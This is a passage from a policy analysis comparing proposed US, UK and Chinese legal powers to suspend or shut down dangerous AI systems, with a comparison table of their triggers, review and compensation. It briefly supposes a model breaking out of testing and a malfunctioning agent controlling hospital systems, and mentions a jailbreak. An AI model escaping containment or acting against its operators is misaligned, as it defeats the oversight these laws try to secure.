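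Independent evaluators would regularly examine each developer and its models, and report any such risk to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the evaluators stayed independent. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

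Safety advocates object that the draft is weaker than the main bill already before Congress. This is a better objection than TechSpot's, which mocks the thresholds for implying that 49 deaths would be acceptable. That criticism is a little unfair, because the thresholds describe the harm a model could cause, and nobody can estimate this precisely enough to separate 49 deaths from 51.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design. If officials had needed a judge's approval in June, they would have had to explain how a jailbreak threatened more than 50 lives when it revealed little that other models couldn't find. On the public evidence, they would probably have lost. The proposal still deserves to be taken seriously, because it would have prevented what looks like a mistake.

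Requiring a judge's approval first would cause delay, but the delay need not be long. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary without hearing the other side, and the order normally lasts up to 14 days. A harder problem is that officials in a real emergency will have little evidence, and a judge may refuse to act on it. Under American surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise spying on a suspected foreign agent immediately in an emergency, but must apply to a judge within seven days. A similar compromise for AI would let officials act as fast as the FRONTIER Act would, and would involve a judge more than a month sooner.

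### The Senate talks and the state of the bills

In September, three senators were negotiating their own bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the company challenge that decision in federal court.

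Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that a bill under negotiation would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. The bill would also override some state laws on AI risks. If it overrode state negligence law and victims could not sue over the federal duty, they would have fewer rights than they have now.

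By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, and has backed a voluntary pact with AI companies instead. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

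### Britain's new clause 12

In the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors, including Conservatives, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let ministers write regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one.

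The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer system.
- An AI system running in a data centre caused this or contributed to it.
- The compromise has a reasonable likelihood of leading to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

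"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a fairly low standard, and it suits an emergency because it depends on what officials could sensibly conclude at the time. The clause also sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, which gives ministers more discretion than the FRONTIER Act would.

The clause is narrow in other respects. A terrorist who used a chatbot to design a pathogen would not have compromised any computer system, so ministers could not use the power to stop the chatbot. The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model that broke out of a test would probably not qualify, so the clause has much the same gap as the Kill Switch Act.

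Turning off a whole data centre could disrupt many unrelated businesses that depend on it. But the clause would make operators prepare by installing the equipment needed for a shutdown, keeping a secure line to the government and holding regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime.

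Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State must report the reasons to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. This would quickly expose a weak or politically motivated order but would not cancel it.

The clause might offer a better route to compensation to an operator that resists an order than to one that obeys it. If officials suspect that an operator is breaking the rules, they can close its premises or switch off its systems themselves. The operator can then apply to the High Court, which can change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. The clause gives no such right to a company that obeys the original order. That company would have to seek ordinary judicial review, in which courts seldom award damages.

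### The powers Britain already has

Ministers could already do much of this under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 2 of the Act lets the government make temporary regulations when an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. An emergency is a situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths and disruption to energy, money, communications or health services, so a large AI-driven cyberattack would qualify.

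Emergency regulations can ban specified activities and let officials confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can act alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The need must be urgent, existing laws must be inadequate or too slow, and the measures must be in proportion to the emergency.

Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, although the government can make new ones. People can also challenge them in court.

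The Act has better checks than new clause 12, and it weakens the argument that Britain has no legal way to stop an AI system. Its weakness is that it puts no duty on AI companies or data centres to build a shutdown mechanism in advance, and officials would have to draft the regulations while the attack continued. The regulations also cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison, which is a mild threat to a large company. No government used these powers in the Act's first 20 years, not even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how fast they would work.

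### Why the British government refused

In early September, members of the House of Lords called for a kill switch for powerful AI systems as a "vital safety net", according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Andy Burnham's government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*.

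The government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is right about an attacker abroad, whom a British ban would not affect. It is less convincing when the dangerous system is running in a British data centre, or when British hospitals have given a malfunctioning agent control of their computers, because turning the system off in Britain would help in both cases.

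Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a different objection, that British companies rely too heavily on foreign technology. A country that can turn off an American model but has nothing to replace it with will hesitate to use the switch. This is a reason to keep backup systems as well as a switch, and it is why the Kill Switch Act's option of moving users to an earlier model is useful.

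On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to the cybersecurity bill. It would help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Regulations would set out the details after consultation with industry. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

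The power's breadth is a fair concern, but limiting it to companies in Britain would exclude nearly all the frontier developers. Inspection would also make any later shutdown better informed. Britain will have difficulty enforcing the power, since a foreign company with few British assets could refuse to cooperate.

The bill was still before Parliament in late October. MPs had not voted on new clause 12 when Parliament's website listed it in June, and the government's refusal makes the clause unlikely to pass.

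China has given its officials broader powers with fewer limits. Its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI risks alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary restrictions on internet communications in a region during a major security incident. Developers also have to register chatbots with the state before opening them to the public, so officials can pressure a company without a special shutdown law.

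### How the powers compare

| | Trigger | Who decides | Proof needed | How long it lasts | Review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | A covered incident that has already occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | None stated | Until the Secretary lifts it | Reconsideration within a week, then an appeals court | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination, then adequate evidence | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing within 40 days; a court only after a final order | None |
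| Anthropic's draft | Almost the same as the FRONTIER Act | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Evidence that convinces the judge | Set by the judge | A judge rules first | None reported |
| Senate talks | An unsafe model | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Federal court | Undecided |
| New clause 12 | A compromised computer system that poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe | No limit | Report to Parliament within 7 days; courts | Only if officials enforce the rules themselves |
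| Civil Contingencies Act | An emergency that has occurred or is about to | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Ministers must be satisfied that the conditions are met | 30 days, or 7 without Parliament's approval | Parliament and the courts | Optional |

The powers in the Kill Switch Act and new clause 12 apply only after something has gone wrong. That protects companies from speculative orders but makes the powers least useful against the largest dangers, because the first incident may itself be the catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act has the best trigger, and its worst feature, the long wait for a judge, would be easy to change.

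None of the American bills clearly provides compensation for a mistaken shutdown, and the Constitution probably does not require it. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to apple trees. The Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay for the cedars, because it could choose to save the more valuable orchards.

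If a court later found a shutdown order unjustified, compensating a developer that had taken reasonable care would give officials a reason to check their evidence. It could also encourage companies to report problems early. When British officials slaughter healthy animals to contain foot-and-mouth disease, the government compensates the farmers, who then have less reason to hide an outbreak. Compensating developers for every shutdown would be a mistake, because it would reward those whose carelessness caused the danger and could make officials hesitate in an emergency.
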